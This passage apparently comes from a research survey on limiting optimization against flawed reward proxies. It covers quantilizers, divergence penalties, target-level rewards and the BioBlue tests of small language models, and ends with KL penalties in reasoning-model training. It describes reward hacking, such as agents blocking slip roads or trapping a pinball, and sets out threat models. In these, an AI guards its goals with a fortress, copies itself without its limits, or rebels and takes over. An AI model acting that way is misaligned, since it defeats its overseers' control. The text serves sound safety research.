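| Never below −c | Maximizer or exact imitator | The larger of: highest proxy score − c; base's average proxy score − k |
| None | Exact imitator | Base's average proxy score − k |

The first row reduces to Taylor's result when c = 0. It also covers the earlier case in which hidden costs and benefits were equally common, where k = 0, c = 1,000 and q = 0.5. In that case the guarantee allows a loss of up to 1,000, which is exactly what the quantilizer lost.

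In the second row, only hidden harm is limited. A maximizer can then lose at most c, so it needs no further protection. A quantilizer is worse off because the base distribution's good average may come from a few actions with enormous hidden benefits, which selecting by the proxy may exclude. Quantilization is therefore the right choice only for designers who think their proxy might greatly overstate an action's value but can't greatly understate it.

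Carey also tested quantilizers on three computer games with deliberately flawed proxies.

| Game | Proxy | True score | Human demonstrations | What the maximizer did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Distance to the right | Speed in reaching the finish | 901 | Stayed on the right-hand hill and never finished |
| Hopper | Forward lean | Time before falling plus distance | 3,835 | Leaned forward and fell over |
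| Video Pinball | Game score | Game score minus a penalty for trapping the ball | 380 | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

Each quantilizer learned to imitate only the best demonstrations, as ranked by the proxy. The plotted results are for q = 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, with five runs at each value. Carey compared the quantilizers with a reinforcement learning agent that maximized the proxy and with a system that imitated all the demonstrations.

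The quantilizers beat the maximizer in all three games. But plain imitation also avoids exploiting the measured reward as a maximizer does, and only the quantilizer with q = 0.01 in Hopper clearly beat the imitator. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. The Video Pinball result is awkward for the theory, because the guarantee holds only in that game, where the unmeasured reward is a penalty and can never be positive.

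A shortage of examples may explain part of this. The best 1% of the demonstrations comes to about 38 in Hopper, nine in Mountain Car and four in Video Pinball. In Video Pinball, lowering q didn't reliably raise the proxy score, so the networks probably failed to learn what set the best games apart. Hopper's proxy was also good within its limits, since people who leaned further forward tended to do better. Carey's experiments support quantilizing a bad proxy rather than maximizing it, but they only slightly support quantilizing over imitation.

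### Penalizing unfamiliar situations

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from the idea that a proxy should be good within its limits. It defines a proxy as a reward that has a positive correlation, r, with the true reward across the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a system optimized for the proxy does worse on the true reward than the base policy.

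Their guarantee uses the chi-squared divergence, χ². This is the average factor by which the things the system does have become more likely than under the base policy, minus 1. If U and V are measured in standard deviations under the base policy, then

gain in V ≥ (gain in U − √(1 − r²)·√χ²)/r

The reasoning takes three steps:

1. On this scale, U equals r·V plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with V and has a standard deviation of √(1 − r²).
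2. A change of policy can raise the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ².
3. At most √(1 − r²)·√χ² of the gain in U can therefore come from the remainder. The rest is r times the gain in V.

With r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, a rise of 0.9 in the proxy guarantees a rise of at least 0.375 in the true reward. If the same proxy rise required a χ² of 4, the true reward could fall by 0.375. Like the Rényi penalties, the χ² penalty penalizes rare extremes much more heavily than KL does.

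Laidlaw and colleagues also changed the penalty so that it applies to differences in how often two policies reach each situation and what they do there. Developers of language models usually penalize differences in the actions that two policies would take in the same situation. The two penalties are equivalent for a chatbot that gives one answer and stops, but they can differ greatly over a long series of actions.

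They tested both kinds of penalty in five settings. In a traffic simulator, the proxy was the average speed of all cars, and the true reward depended on commuting times. The maximizer used the self-driving cars to block the slip roads, so the motorway flowed freely while the cars on the slip roads waited indefinitely. In a pandemic simulator, the proxy left out the political cost of restrictions. In a small gardening game, a robot could raise its score by standing in a sprinkler, because all the tomatoes looked watered from there. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, and higher numbers are better.

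| Setting | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on situations and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not tested |
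| Tomato garden | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

In every setting, optimizing the proxy without a penalty was disastrous, while optimizing it with the χ² penalty beat the base policy. The penalized version achieved most of the gain from training on the true reward in the traffic simulator, but little of it in the pandemic setting.

### Controlling blood glucose

The glucose setting involves blood sugar, Ashby's first example of an essential variable. In type 1 diabetes, the pancreas makes little or no insulin, which breaks one of the main circuits that hold blood sugar steady. In the simulator, an AI system reads the patient's glucose level and gives insulin. The true reward reflects the patient's health. The proxy puts more weight on the cost of insulin, which always falls when the system gives less.

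A KL penalty on actions failed here. The system could give slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step without incurring much of a penalty, but the shortfalls accumulated until typical glucose levels were far outside the healthy range. Even at its best setting, this penalty left patients no better off than the base policy did (−73.4 against −72.6).

When the penalty included the glucose levels that the system reached, the result improved to −48.9 with KL and −47.6 with χ². Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from including glucose levels, and very little from the choice of divergence. The χ² version closed about 86% of the gap between the base policy and a system trained on the true reward.

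Bateson's principle describes this failure well. A monotone score pushed a variable past its limit through steps that each looked harmless. His diagnosis also fits, because the penalty on actions left out the part of the circuit that would have shown the damage. The successful penalty resembles homeostasis in that it discourages unusually high or low glucose levels, but its standard is what the base policy normally does, not what is healthy. If the base policy kept patients' glucose too high, the penalty would tend to keep it there too.

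The best result in the diabetes setting came from a system trained on the true reward without the penalty, which did slightly better than the penalized system trained on the wrong reward. Designers can also write the target level into the objective itself, as the BioBlue tests do.

### Thresholds for secondary goals

Satisficing has had fewer tests on language models. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) cites Simon as the inspiration for SITAlign, a method that maximizes one goal while keeping others above set thresholds. At each step as the model writes, SITAlign considers ten possible next tokens, estimates how a text that continues with each would score on every goal, and adjusts the tokens' probabilities.

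The case for thresholds came from a small experiment in which a reward model scored the harmlessness of answers from −36 to 0. GPT-4 judged over 90% of the answers that scored −12 or higher to be harmless, so raising the score much further would gain little. In the main test, SITAlign maximized helpfulness subject to a threshold on harmlessness, while a rival method maximized a weighted sum of the two. GPT-4 compared each method's answers with those of an ordinary model, and SITAlign won or tied on helpfulness more often than the rival, by a margin of 22.3%. With humour as the secondary goal, the margin was about 10%. The rival scored higher on the secondary goals, as expected, because it keeps trying to increase them.

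One example suggests that harmlessness may have an optimum as well as a threshold. When asked about tools for dismembering a body, a model optimized only for harmlessness replied "I don't know. NO! NO! Why?" SITAlign refused to help but mentioned legal ways of dealing with human remains. The first reply came at the expense of helpfulness, much as the calcium level that produced the heaviest chickens came at the expense of their bones.

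SITAlign is only partly a satisficer, because it still maximizes its main goal, subject to a KL penalty. Its thresholds also apply to an average over possible continuations, so an individual answer can fall below them. The paper's conclusion leaves open whether thresholds reduce over-optimization. They might prevent damage to the goals that someone thought to list, but offer no protection if the main reward model scores helpfulness incorrectly.

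### Correcting the score instead of the search

If over-optimization comes from a reward model's overestimates, developers could try to remove them. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, tried this by training a reward model against an opponent that, at each step, drew 64 answers from a language model and picked the one with the highest reward. The training lowered the reward of the chosen answers relative to ordinary ones but still required the reward model to predict the human preferences in its data, so an answer could keep a high reward only if the data supported it.

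They then trained a billion-parameter model to summarize online posts, using either the ordinary or the pessimistic reward model, with and without a KL penalty. A larger language model judged how often the summaries were better than human ones.

| Reward model | Win rate with KL penalty | KL from reference | Win rate without penalty | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 9.2 | 7.2% | 192.6 |
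| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 11.6 | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without a penalty, the ordinary reward model produced terrible summaries and the pessimistic one produced the best in the table. Adding the penalty made the pessimistic model's results worse. A system can therefore move very far from its base policy without harm if it optimizes a sound score, which counts against treating distance as harmful in itself.

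The practical gain on this task was small, 40.8% compared with 40.2% for the ordinary method. It was larger on a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, where the pessimistic method scored 98.3 and the ordinary method with a penalty scored 91.8. Both tasks are narrow and the models were small. A reward model that withstands an opponent with 64 tries may still contain errors that a much stronger search would find.

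Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, kept the reward model unchanged but subtracted a penalty for unfamiliar answers from its score. They trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. The second network's error is larger on answers unlike those it was trained on, so the error measures how unfamiliar an answer is. They used the penalized score to choose among n answers, with n up to 512, from a language model with 3 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best n and then at n = 512.

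| Test | Reward only | Reward minus penalty | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3, then 71.5 | 82.6, then 81.1 | 81.3, then 80.3 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5, then 8.5 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 13.6, then 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3, then 1.7 | 18.5, then 11.0 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

On school mathematics, the penalty nearly removed the fall and also raised the peak. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th place. On another problem, the penalty moved a short, correct solution from 976th to first.

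The second network had learned only from school mathematics. On the other two tests, choosing the most familiar answer worked better than combining familiarity with the reward. Similarly, in Carey's games, plain imitation usually matched or beat selection by a flawed score. On BigBench-Hard, the reward model was so misleading that giving it any weight made the results worse.

The strength of the penalty also has an optimum. As Yu and colleagues raised its weight from 0 to 0.8, accuracy at n = 512 on school mathematics rose from 71.2% to 81.0%, then fell to 79.8% when the reward had no weight. The curve is fairly flat near the top, so a roughly chosen weight would have lost little accuracy on this test.

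### A different limit for each question

A fixed amount of caution can be too much for one question and too little for another, so *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) adjusts it to the scores of each question's answers. If only a few answers score near the maximum, the method strongly favours high scorers, since these may be rare good answers. If many do, it selects more gently, because small differences in score are then more likely to be errors. Hsu and colleagues call the second case heavy-tailed, whereas Kwa and colleagues use the term for errors without an upper limit.

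The method moves between two ways of weighting answers. A KL penalty leads to exponential weighting, and a χ² penalty leads to roughly linear weighting. Suppose two answers are equally common and score 1 and 0.5, and the penalty's strength is 0.1. Exponential weighting makes the better-scoring answer 148 times as likely to be chosen as the other, while linear weighting makes it only 1.8 times as likely.

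Hsu and colleagues tested the adaptive method on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and general instructions, with up to 1,024 answers per question. With ordinary best-of-n, quality typically rose and then fell. With a fixed χ² penalty, quality stopped improving early but stayed level. The adaptive method generally reached a higher quality than the fixed penalty and avoided the fall. Its tail estimates are unreliable with fewer than about 50 answers, and someone has to check the method's own settings against known results.

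The best limit on optimization differs even between questions given to the same model, so a developer cannot look up the right amount the way a farmer can look up how much calcium quail need.

### Where to stop

Nearly all of these methods require someone to choose a number, such as n, q, a threshold or the strength of a penalty. The choice is easy when the true score is available, as it was to the researchers, because a developer can plot the true score against the number and pick the value where the score peaks. Laidlaw and colleagues' table, for instance, gives the result for each penalty at the strength that earned the highest true reward. Their theory also gives a recommended strength, √(1 − r²) times the standard deviation of the proxy, but calculating r also requires true rewards for at least a sample of the base policy's behavior.

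Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, looked for a rule based on something that developers do know, the number of human comparisons behind the reward model. They assume that the true rewards of possible answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. If M is the number of comparisons, K the permitted KL divergence and p the share of possible answers that suit a given question, they prove that

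gain in true reward ≤ σ√(2·min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

So a KL divergence much beyond ln(1 + 2pM) cannot help, because the comparisons don't contain enough information to use it. If p were 1%, collecting 500 times as many comparisons, 300,000 instead of 600, would raise this limit only from about 2.6 nats to 8.7.

They tested the predicted growth with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. As M rose from 600 to 300,000, the highest gold score from best-of-n grew roughly as √(ln M). The pattern held for all three proxy sizes and when random errors reversed about a third of the labels.

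This is useful for deciding how much data to buy, but it does not locate the peak. Nobody knows p for a real language model, and the bound levels off beyond the limit instead of falling, so it can't show where harm begins. Aouad and colleagues found the best n for each proxy by looking at the gold score, so they tested how high the peak is but not whether a developer could have found it without a gold score.

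Developers can estimate the true score by asking people to judge a sample of answers at each stage. These judgments are another proxy, though usually a better one than the reward model. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments leave out the gap between what people rate highly and what they want. They mention a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, that learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball. Gold models are also imperfect proxies. Laidlaw and colleagues found that enough optimization could exploit even the reward model they treated as the truth, so they did not train a chatbot on it.

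A stopping point found on one system may also fail on a more capable one. Gao and colleagues studied models too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and they warned that their curves may not hold for models that can.

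## Experiments with objectives that have a target level

A designer who took Bateson literally would write the optimum into the objective, so that the system loses points for exceeding it as well as for falling short. Roland Pihlakas, an AI safety researcher, argued for this approach in 2025. Quantilizers and KL penalties instead leave the objective open-ended and limit how far a system may pursue it.

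Pihlakas starts from animals, which need food, warmth and company, and for which an excess of any of these harms the very need that it serves. An AI system should likewise have many goals, each with a target range. One simple reward of this kind is

R = −Σ wᵢ·(xᵢ − tᵢ)²

where xᵢ is the level of variable i, tᵢ is its target and wᵢ is its importance. Squaring makes one large deviation worse than several small ones. If two equally important variables are each 2 units off target, the system loses 8 points, but if one is 4 units off and the other is exactly right, it loses 16. Bringing a variable from 10 units off to 9 gains 19 points, while bringing it from 2 to 1 gains only 3, so the system does best by attending to whatever is furthest from its target. When everything is in range it has little reason to act at all. Pihlakas reports having built planning software for workforces on similar lines,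 which has been in use for 15 years.

Pihlakas calls this stricter than mild optimization. A mild optimizer rewarded for each paperclip may stop at a sensible number, but if it overshoots, its reward doesn't fall. The formula above penalizes a surplus as much as a shortage of the same size. It is stricter only about the goal, though, and doesn't limit how hard the system may work to hit its targets.

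Some goals have no natural upper limit. Pihlakas gives the example of money, which Bateson also singled out. Pihlakas recommends giving such goals diminishing returns, so that each additional unit is worth less than the last and the system eventually does better by pursuing something else.

### Reward as distance covered

Neuroscientists had already worked out how a learning system could pursue such targets. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, wanted to explain how an animal that must keep its blood sugar and temperature steady learns complicated behaviour such as foraging. They defined an animal's drive as its distance from its targets:

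D = (Σ |tᵢ − xᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The reward for an action is how much it reduces D. The exponents n and m determine how the distance grows, and the model matches animal behaviour when n > m > 1.

With n = 4 and m = 2, the drive for a single variable is the square of its deviation. An animal that is 6 units short of food and eats 2 units reduces its drive from 36 to 16, which earns a reward of 20. If it is only 2 units short, the same meal earns 4, and if it is already at its target, the meal earns −4. A strong need also reduces the reward for meeting other needs, as Keramati and Gutkin note. If the animal is 2 units short of food and 6 units short of water, the same meal earns only about 0.22, because thirst accounts for nearly all of the drive.

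When reward is defined as a reduction in deviation, an animal that creates deviations in order to correct them loses reward overall, as long as it values early rewards more than late ones. Suppose each step's delay reduces a reward's value by a tenth. An animal that raises its drive from 0 to 9 and then brings it back down receives a total reward of −9 + 0.9 × 9, or −0.9. Without discounting, the two steps would cancel out, and the animal would lose no reward however dangerous the detour was. Keramati and Gutkin proved that, with discounting, the behaviour that maximizes reward also minimizes total discounted deviation.

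In one simulation, agents started 30 units from their target without knowing which actions were good. At each step, an agent could move one unit up or down. None of the 100,000 agents went more than 61 units from the target in its 1,500 steps. Early excursions tended to be short because a long run of moves in one direction is unlikely, and the agent learned from each excursion not to repeat it.

This model supports Bateson's picture of the organism and confirms that the picture is compatible with maximizing, since the animal keeps its body near the targets by maximizing reward. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* uses the same definition of reward with deep neural networks.

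Target levels don't remove the problem of proxies either. An animal cannot wait for digestion before it learns from a meal, so in the model it uses taste and smell to estimate how much a food will relieve its hunger. Saccharin tastes as if it will relieve hunger, and animals work for it, but it has no calories. Keramati and Gutkin's proof holds only if these estimates are right on average. If they are not, an animal can overeat while pursuing a sensible target. An AI system that reads a faulty sensor could make the same mistake.

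### Two language models and a target of 100

A language model receives its goals in words, so it might interpret "enough" correctly without a special reward. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested this on Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small models released in 2024. They did most of the work during a hackathon of about a week and revised the paper in February 2026. Each model ran through four text simulations ten times each, with 100 steps per run. At each step, the model received some numbers and replied with how much to harvest or eat. Its earlier moves stayed in its context.

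| Simulation | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Renewable resource | Harvest potatoes that regrow faster when more are left | GPT-4o mini often harvested too little, Claude 3.5 Haiku too much |
| One target | Keep one bodily variable near its target despite random changes | Both models mostly succeeded |
| Two targets | Do the same for two independent variables | Both models sometimes drove one variable far too high |
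| Two open-ended goals | Divide up to 10 units a step between goals with diminishing returns | Both models often gave everything to one goal |

The models could not lower a variable directly. If it was too high, they had to eat nothing and wait for the random changes to bring it down. They managed this with one variable, so they evidently understood the rule.

In one run with two variables, GPT-4o mini began sensibly, but by the 30th step the second variable was about 300 above its target of 100. The model then increased the portion almost every time it fed that variable, from 15 to 20 to 25 and eventually to 325, and the run ended with the variable 10,978 above target. Meanwhile, it managed the first variable well. On the last step, that variable was 6 below target, and the model gave it exactly 6. The model could still correct a shortage, but it applied that rule to only one of the two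 variables.

Other failures were smaller. In another run, GPT-4o mini kept both variables close to target for about 40 steps, then overfed the second until it was more than 200 above target. Claude 3.5 Haiku spent part of one run using only portions of 0 and 7, and let a variable drift to 15 above target.

The open-ended goals produced a similar collapse. In one run, GPT-4o mini began by giving 5 units to each goal, then shifted one unit at a time to the second goal until it was giving it all 10 from the sixth step on. The first goal ended with a total of 125 and the second with 1,105. If rewards grew with the logarithm of the total, the last unit would have been worth nearly nine times as much if given to the neglected goal. The instructions for this run stated that balancing the goals was beneficial, a hint that improved results overall but did not prevent such failures.

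### What BioBlue can explain

Pihlakas and Kuriakose offer four possible explanations:

- The models may copy the pattern of their own recent moves instead of returning to the instructions. A slight rise in portions then becomes a trend to continue.
- They may fall back on maximizing when uncertain, because reinforcement learning usually treats more reward as better.
- Their training may have added several goals together with fixed weights, in which case giving everything to one goal is often good enough.
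- A long, repetitive task may push a model's internal state towards erratic behaviour.

In another version of its abstract, *BioBlue* favours copying as the explanation and says it is still unknown why the runaway behaviour appears only with several goals. Copying fits the steady rise from 15 to 325 better than the other explanations do. If copying is the cause, hiding the earlier moves should prevent the runaway behaviour. This would be easy to test, because choosing a portion requires only the current levels and the targets. Pihlakas and Kuriakose kept the earlier moves visible largely to expose this kind of weakness.

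The experiment didn't penalize the models while a variable stayed within 10 units of its target, but it also rewarded them for eating, which gave them some reason to eat too much. This complicates the result, though it can't be the whole explanation, because the single-target simulation also rewarded the action taken and the models coped there. A cleaner experiment would have based the reward only on distance from the target.

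The paper also gives no failure rates. Pihlakas and Kuriakose identified patterns partly by reading the logs, and they chose striking runs as examples. Ten runs per model are enough to show that a failure can happen, but too few to estimate how often it does. Both models are now more than two years old, so the numbers should not be applied to newer systems, which handle far longer tasks.

More importantly for Bateson's principle, the experiment tested models that were given a target in their instructions, not models trained on a reward with a peak. It shows that a model told about an optimum may still not keep to it. Pihlakas and Kuriakose think training on curved rewards would help, which is plausible, but their simulations do not test this.

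### The cost of being sure

A system that does keep to its targets can still be dangerous. Suppose it must keep 100 paperclips in a bin and loses points equal to the square of any deviation from that number. If there is a 1% chance that somebody will take 10 of them, its expected loss is 0.01 × 10², or 1 point. A lock that reduces the chance to 0.1% saves 0.9 points. A guard who reduces it to 0.01% saves another 0.09, and a fortress would save a little more. The gains shrink but never reach zero, so a system with no other objectives keeps adding protection, like the machine told to make exactly a thousand paperclips.

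Even the animal model shows an early form of this behaviour. Keramati and Gutkin describe an experiment in which animals received ethanol, which lowers body temperature, after a distinctive cue. Over eight days, the drop in temperature faded. When the experimenters then gave the cue without the ethanol, the animals' temperature rose above normal, because they had learned to warm themselves in advance. Simulated agents learned to do the same. Preventing a deviation before it happens is sensible for a body, but a capable machine has many more ways to do it.

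One remedy is a tolerance band like the one in *BioBlue*. If the system loses nothing for deviations of up to 10 paperclips, the thief who takes 10 causes no loss and the lock is pointless. But a one-in-a-million chance that somebody takes all 100 would still add 0.000001 × 90², or 0.0081 points, to the expected loss, because that deviation is 90 beyond the edge of the band. The system therefore still has a reason to guard against large disturbances, though not small ones.

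That reason is now very weak, which is the best argument for a target. The reward can never exceed zero, so no plan can gain the system more than 0.0081 points, whereas a system rewarded for every paperclip has no such ceiling. With several goals, building the fortress will usually lose the system more reward than it gains, since it uses money, time and attention that the other goals need. Pihlakas replies to the objection in roughly this way, and adds that even safety checks should have diminishing returns, or a system might use all its resources to prove that it is safe.

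The reply works only if building the fortress would set back one of the system's own goals. If the damage falls on things outside those goals, 0.0081 points may be enough reason to build it. A critic of Pihlakas also raised a version of Armstrong's objection to satisficers, that a system too lazy to build a fortress could rent a server and run a copy of its own program with the laziness removed.

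Pihlakas answered that a system should be accountable for what its copies do, and that nobody should give a powerful system only one goal. Pihlakas also pointed out that people who order 100 paperclips seldom want them guarded forever, because somebody will come to collect them. An objective that ends at delivery leaves much less to guard. These are good rules, but they can restrain a system only if designers write them into its goals. Pihlakas accepts that target levels are only one of several necessary safeguards.

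### Aiming at an average

Jobst Heitzig and three colleagues avoid the incentive more directly. In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, users specify a set of acceptable expected totals instead of a quantity to maximize. A shopper might ask for a total of 10 apples and oranges at no more than €1 each. The system must make the expected totals fall inside that set, and every plan that does so counts as equally successful.

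Suppose the target is an expected total of 50 for a single quantity. The system freely picks an action, perhaps because it seems safe, and calculates that this action would lead to 60. It then finds a second action that would lead to 20 and chooses between them at random, taking the first with probability 0.75. The average is 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 20 = 50. After each step, the system works out which averages are still acceptable for the rest of the task and repeats the procedure.

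If a system of this kind already has a plan with an expected total of 100 paperclips, it gains nothing by building a fortress to make that total more certain. But the same property permits wild swings, since an even chance of 0 or 200 paperclips also averages 100. An animal whose blood sugar was far too low half the time and far too high the other half would die, even though its average was normal.

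Heitzig and his colleagues describe ways to make the system prefer plans with less variation. If the system minimized variation as far as possible, however, the fortress would become attractive again. They advise against optimizing safety measures as far as possible, and suggest choosing at random among adequate actions, much as a quantilizer does, with safer actions more likely to be chosen. The measures they consider include the KL divergence from a default policy and how much disorder the system could cause if it failed.

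The method can also handle probabilities. Users might require a good outcome with a probability of at least 95% and a bad one with a probability of at most 1%. Because the method also accepts upper limits, they could ask for a success rate between 95% and 99%, which would set an optimum for certainty itself. A system whose plan was 99.99% certain to succeed would then have to choose a less certain one. That sounds odd, but it would remove the reason for building the fortress, which was to gain the last fraction of a per cent.

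The guarantee holds exactly only if the system knows the probability of every consequence, there are finitely many situations, and the system never returns to a situation it has left. Early experiments suggest that a system with only one quantity to control could learn what it needs, but nobody can yet supply a complete model of the world in which a general AI assistant acts.

### A curve that flattens

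Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes a different curve for a different danger. Forethought, a research organization, assumes that training may give an AI system goals that its developers did not intend, and asks how to keep such a system from rebelling. Its answer is to make money and other resources worth less to the system the more it has:

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

Here w is the system's wealth and α sets how quickly the curve flattens. At α = 0.01 with w in dollars, the first dollar adds about 0.01 to utility, and the thousand-and-first adds about 1/22,000 as much. Utility never reaches 1, however large w becomes.

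Suppose the system thinks that a rebellion has a 50% chance of winning it everything and would otherwise leave it with nothing. Rebelling is then worth at most 0.5. If it cooperates, its developers promise to pay it x dollars, and it thinks there is a 51% chance that they will keep their word. It prefers to cooperate if

0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5

which holds once x is about $394. Paid as a steady income at a discount rate of 10% a year, that is roughly 10 cents a day. A system that valued every dollar equally would want nearly the whole universe. But no payment is large enough if the system is more confident of winning a rebellion than of being paid, so the proposal is meant for systems that are not yet powerful enough to be sure of success.

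This curve has no peak, so the system still prefers $1,001 to $1,000. Bateson called the belief that more money is always better antibiological. Forethought would like systems that don't care about acquiring resources at all, but doubts that developers can train them, since resources help with almost any goal. Its proposal therefore accepts that the system will always prefer more and limits what is at stake.

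There is also a best amount of risk aversion. At α = 0.01, a system prefers a 51% chance of getting $394 by cooperating to a 99% chance of getting $10 by stealing. At α = 0.1, the system steals, because theft has an expected utility of 0.63 and the expected utility of cooperation cannot exceed 0.51.

### Risk aversion and quantilization

When a reader brought up quantilizers, Forethought replied that they are similar in spirit to risk-averse systems but differ in two ways: a risk-averse system can be an ordinary maximizer of expected utility, and nobody has settled how to train a quantilizer.

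A quantilizer chooses partly at random and can't make any action much more likely than it is under the base distribution. A risk-averse system can search without limit and take an action that no person has ever taken. But it needs no base distribution, so its safety doesn't depend on anyone having behaved well before. It also has less reason than a quantilizer to alter itself, because its preferences are consistent and an opponent can't exploit them with a series of bad bets.

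But because it remains a maximizer, the objection from certainty still fully applies. The utility curve flattens above zero and falls steeply below it. Forethought gives the example of a system whose utility rises with blue paperclips and falls with red ones. It would give up a near-certain, unlimited supply of blue paperclips to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red ones, because 2,000 red paperclips have a utility of about −485 million. Such a system might have reason to take over the world to ensure that no red paperclips appear.

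Forethought answers that payment is a more dependable form of insurance. If the system could spend its wages on 394 blue paperclips, the disaster of 2,000 red ones would be about 51 times less bad. It therefore prefers a slightly higher chance of softening the disaster to a slightly lower chance of preventing it. This works for moderate risks, but if an instruction would make a very rare disaster 1,000 times as likely, the system will obey only if it is more than 99.9% sure of having and spending its wages when the disaster comes. Forethought advises against giving a risk-averse system the sole goal of increasing human welfare, because it might try to end humanity to rule out a worse fate.

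It seems doubtful that diminishing returns would also stop a system from using up the world's resources to check that it had finished its task, although one reader thought they would. To a system that already has $1,000, another dollar is worth almost nothing, so limiting the value of money weakens the system's reason not to spend that dollar on one more check. Limiting the value of checking, as Pihlakas recommends, would help.

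### Training a system to prefer the sure thing

Forethought suggests several ways of training this attitude. Some use familiar techniques, such as writing risk aversion into the document that describes how a system should behave, or rewarding cautious answers to hypothetical questions. Two others are more ambitious and pay the system. Developers could offer it real gambles, such as a choice between $4 for certain and an even chance of $10, and reward the choices that fit the curve. Or they could pay it during ordinary training, with payments that grow faster than its score. If each success adds 0.1 to utility and α = 0.01, the first success pays $10.54, the second $11.78 and the ninth $69.31.

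A system trained on its score would choose five certain successes over an even chance of nine or none, because the gamble averages only 4.5. The five successes pay about $69 in total, while the gamble pays about $115 on average. The system therefore learns to take the smaller, safer sum by pursuing the higher score. It is still maximizing, but developers have arranged the payments so that the choices that maximize its score are also financially cautious.

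Risk aversion has to persist when the stakes rise from a few dollars to a chance of controlling the world. Forethought reports that Kristina Zhang and colleagues trained language models on low stakes with several methods, and that the models' risk aversion carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to astronomically high stakes. The fortunes in those choices were hypothetical, and developers cannot safely offer a system a real opportunity to take over, so they would have to infer its behavior from smaller gambles.

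## What AI developers do in practice

The KL penalty is the only limit on optimization described so far that has become a standard part of training language models. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the penalty's use both in training on people's preferences and in training reasoning models without a reward model.

Developers use the penalty partly to keep a model from exploiting the reward model's errors. *ReviewGuard* (2026), which describes a model that assists with peer review, sets the penalty's coefficient to 0.1 "to prevent over-optimization". The penalty also steadies training. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) describes small experiments in which the reward came only at the end of a task. Without a penalty, a popular training method's error grew instead of shrinking. The penalty there held the model close to the version that had just produced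 the training data, which has little to do with bad proxies.

Even a tiny penalty can also prevent the distribution collapse that Korbak and colleagues described. In the theoretical model of *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), training without a penalty leaves only the valid strategies that were most likely at the start. Suppose a base model solves a problem with algebra 3% of the time and with geometry 2% of the time, and both methods always give the right answer. Without a penalty, the fully trained model would use only algebra, but even a tiny penalty preserves the three-to-two ratio, so the model uses algebra 60% of the time.

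### Reasoning models and the missing penalty

In 2025, many developers began training models to reason at length by rewarding answers that a program can check, such as the solution to a mathematics problem. In the most common method, the model writes several answers to each question, and training makes those that score above their average more likely. The original version of this method includes a KL penalty.

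*DAPO* (2025), by researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, removed the KL penalty, which limits how far training moves a model from its starting point. The researchers considered this limit useful when training from human feedback, which should adjust a model only slightly, but unnecessary when training a model to reason at length, which can change it a great deal. They also replaced the reward model with a rule that gives 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, because reward models are prone to reward hacking. This second change matters more to the case for dropping the penalty, because a large change to the model would be safe if the score had no errors, but is not safe just because it is expected.

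Other developers varied in their use of the penalty. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), published by DeepSeek two months earlier, kept a small penalty. *MiMo* (2025), from Xiaomi, and *Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, report dropping it. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a corrected version. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) used a penalty for only part of a trillion-parameter model's training.

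| Model | Date | KL penalty in reasoning training |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 0.001, with a new reference model every 400 steps |
| DAPO | March 2025 | None |
| MiMo | May 2025 | None |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Yes, but the best strength varies by subject |
| Olmo 3 | December 2025 | None |
| Ring-2.5-1T-Zero | July 2026 | In the first stage only |

The usual reason for dropping the penalty is that it limits the model. *MiMo* reports that removing it let the model reach its "full potential" without making training unstable. Tang and colleagues thought that a penalty would needlessly restrict exploration once they had a strong starting point. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) instead cites a lack of memory, because the penalty requires a second copy of the model for comparison and two copies did not fit in the memory of the two processors available.

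Developers who keep the penalty often make it very weak. At a coefficient of 0.001, each nat of divergence lowers the reward by a thousandth of a point. If a correct answer earns one point, a gain of one percentage point in accuracy offsets the penalty for 10 nats. Cohen and colleagues' teacher learned to answer a student with silence on that same budget of 10 nats. *Euston* (2026), which uses the same coefficient on a smaller model, calls it low and gives this as a reason to test the model's general abilities after training.

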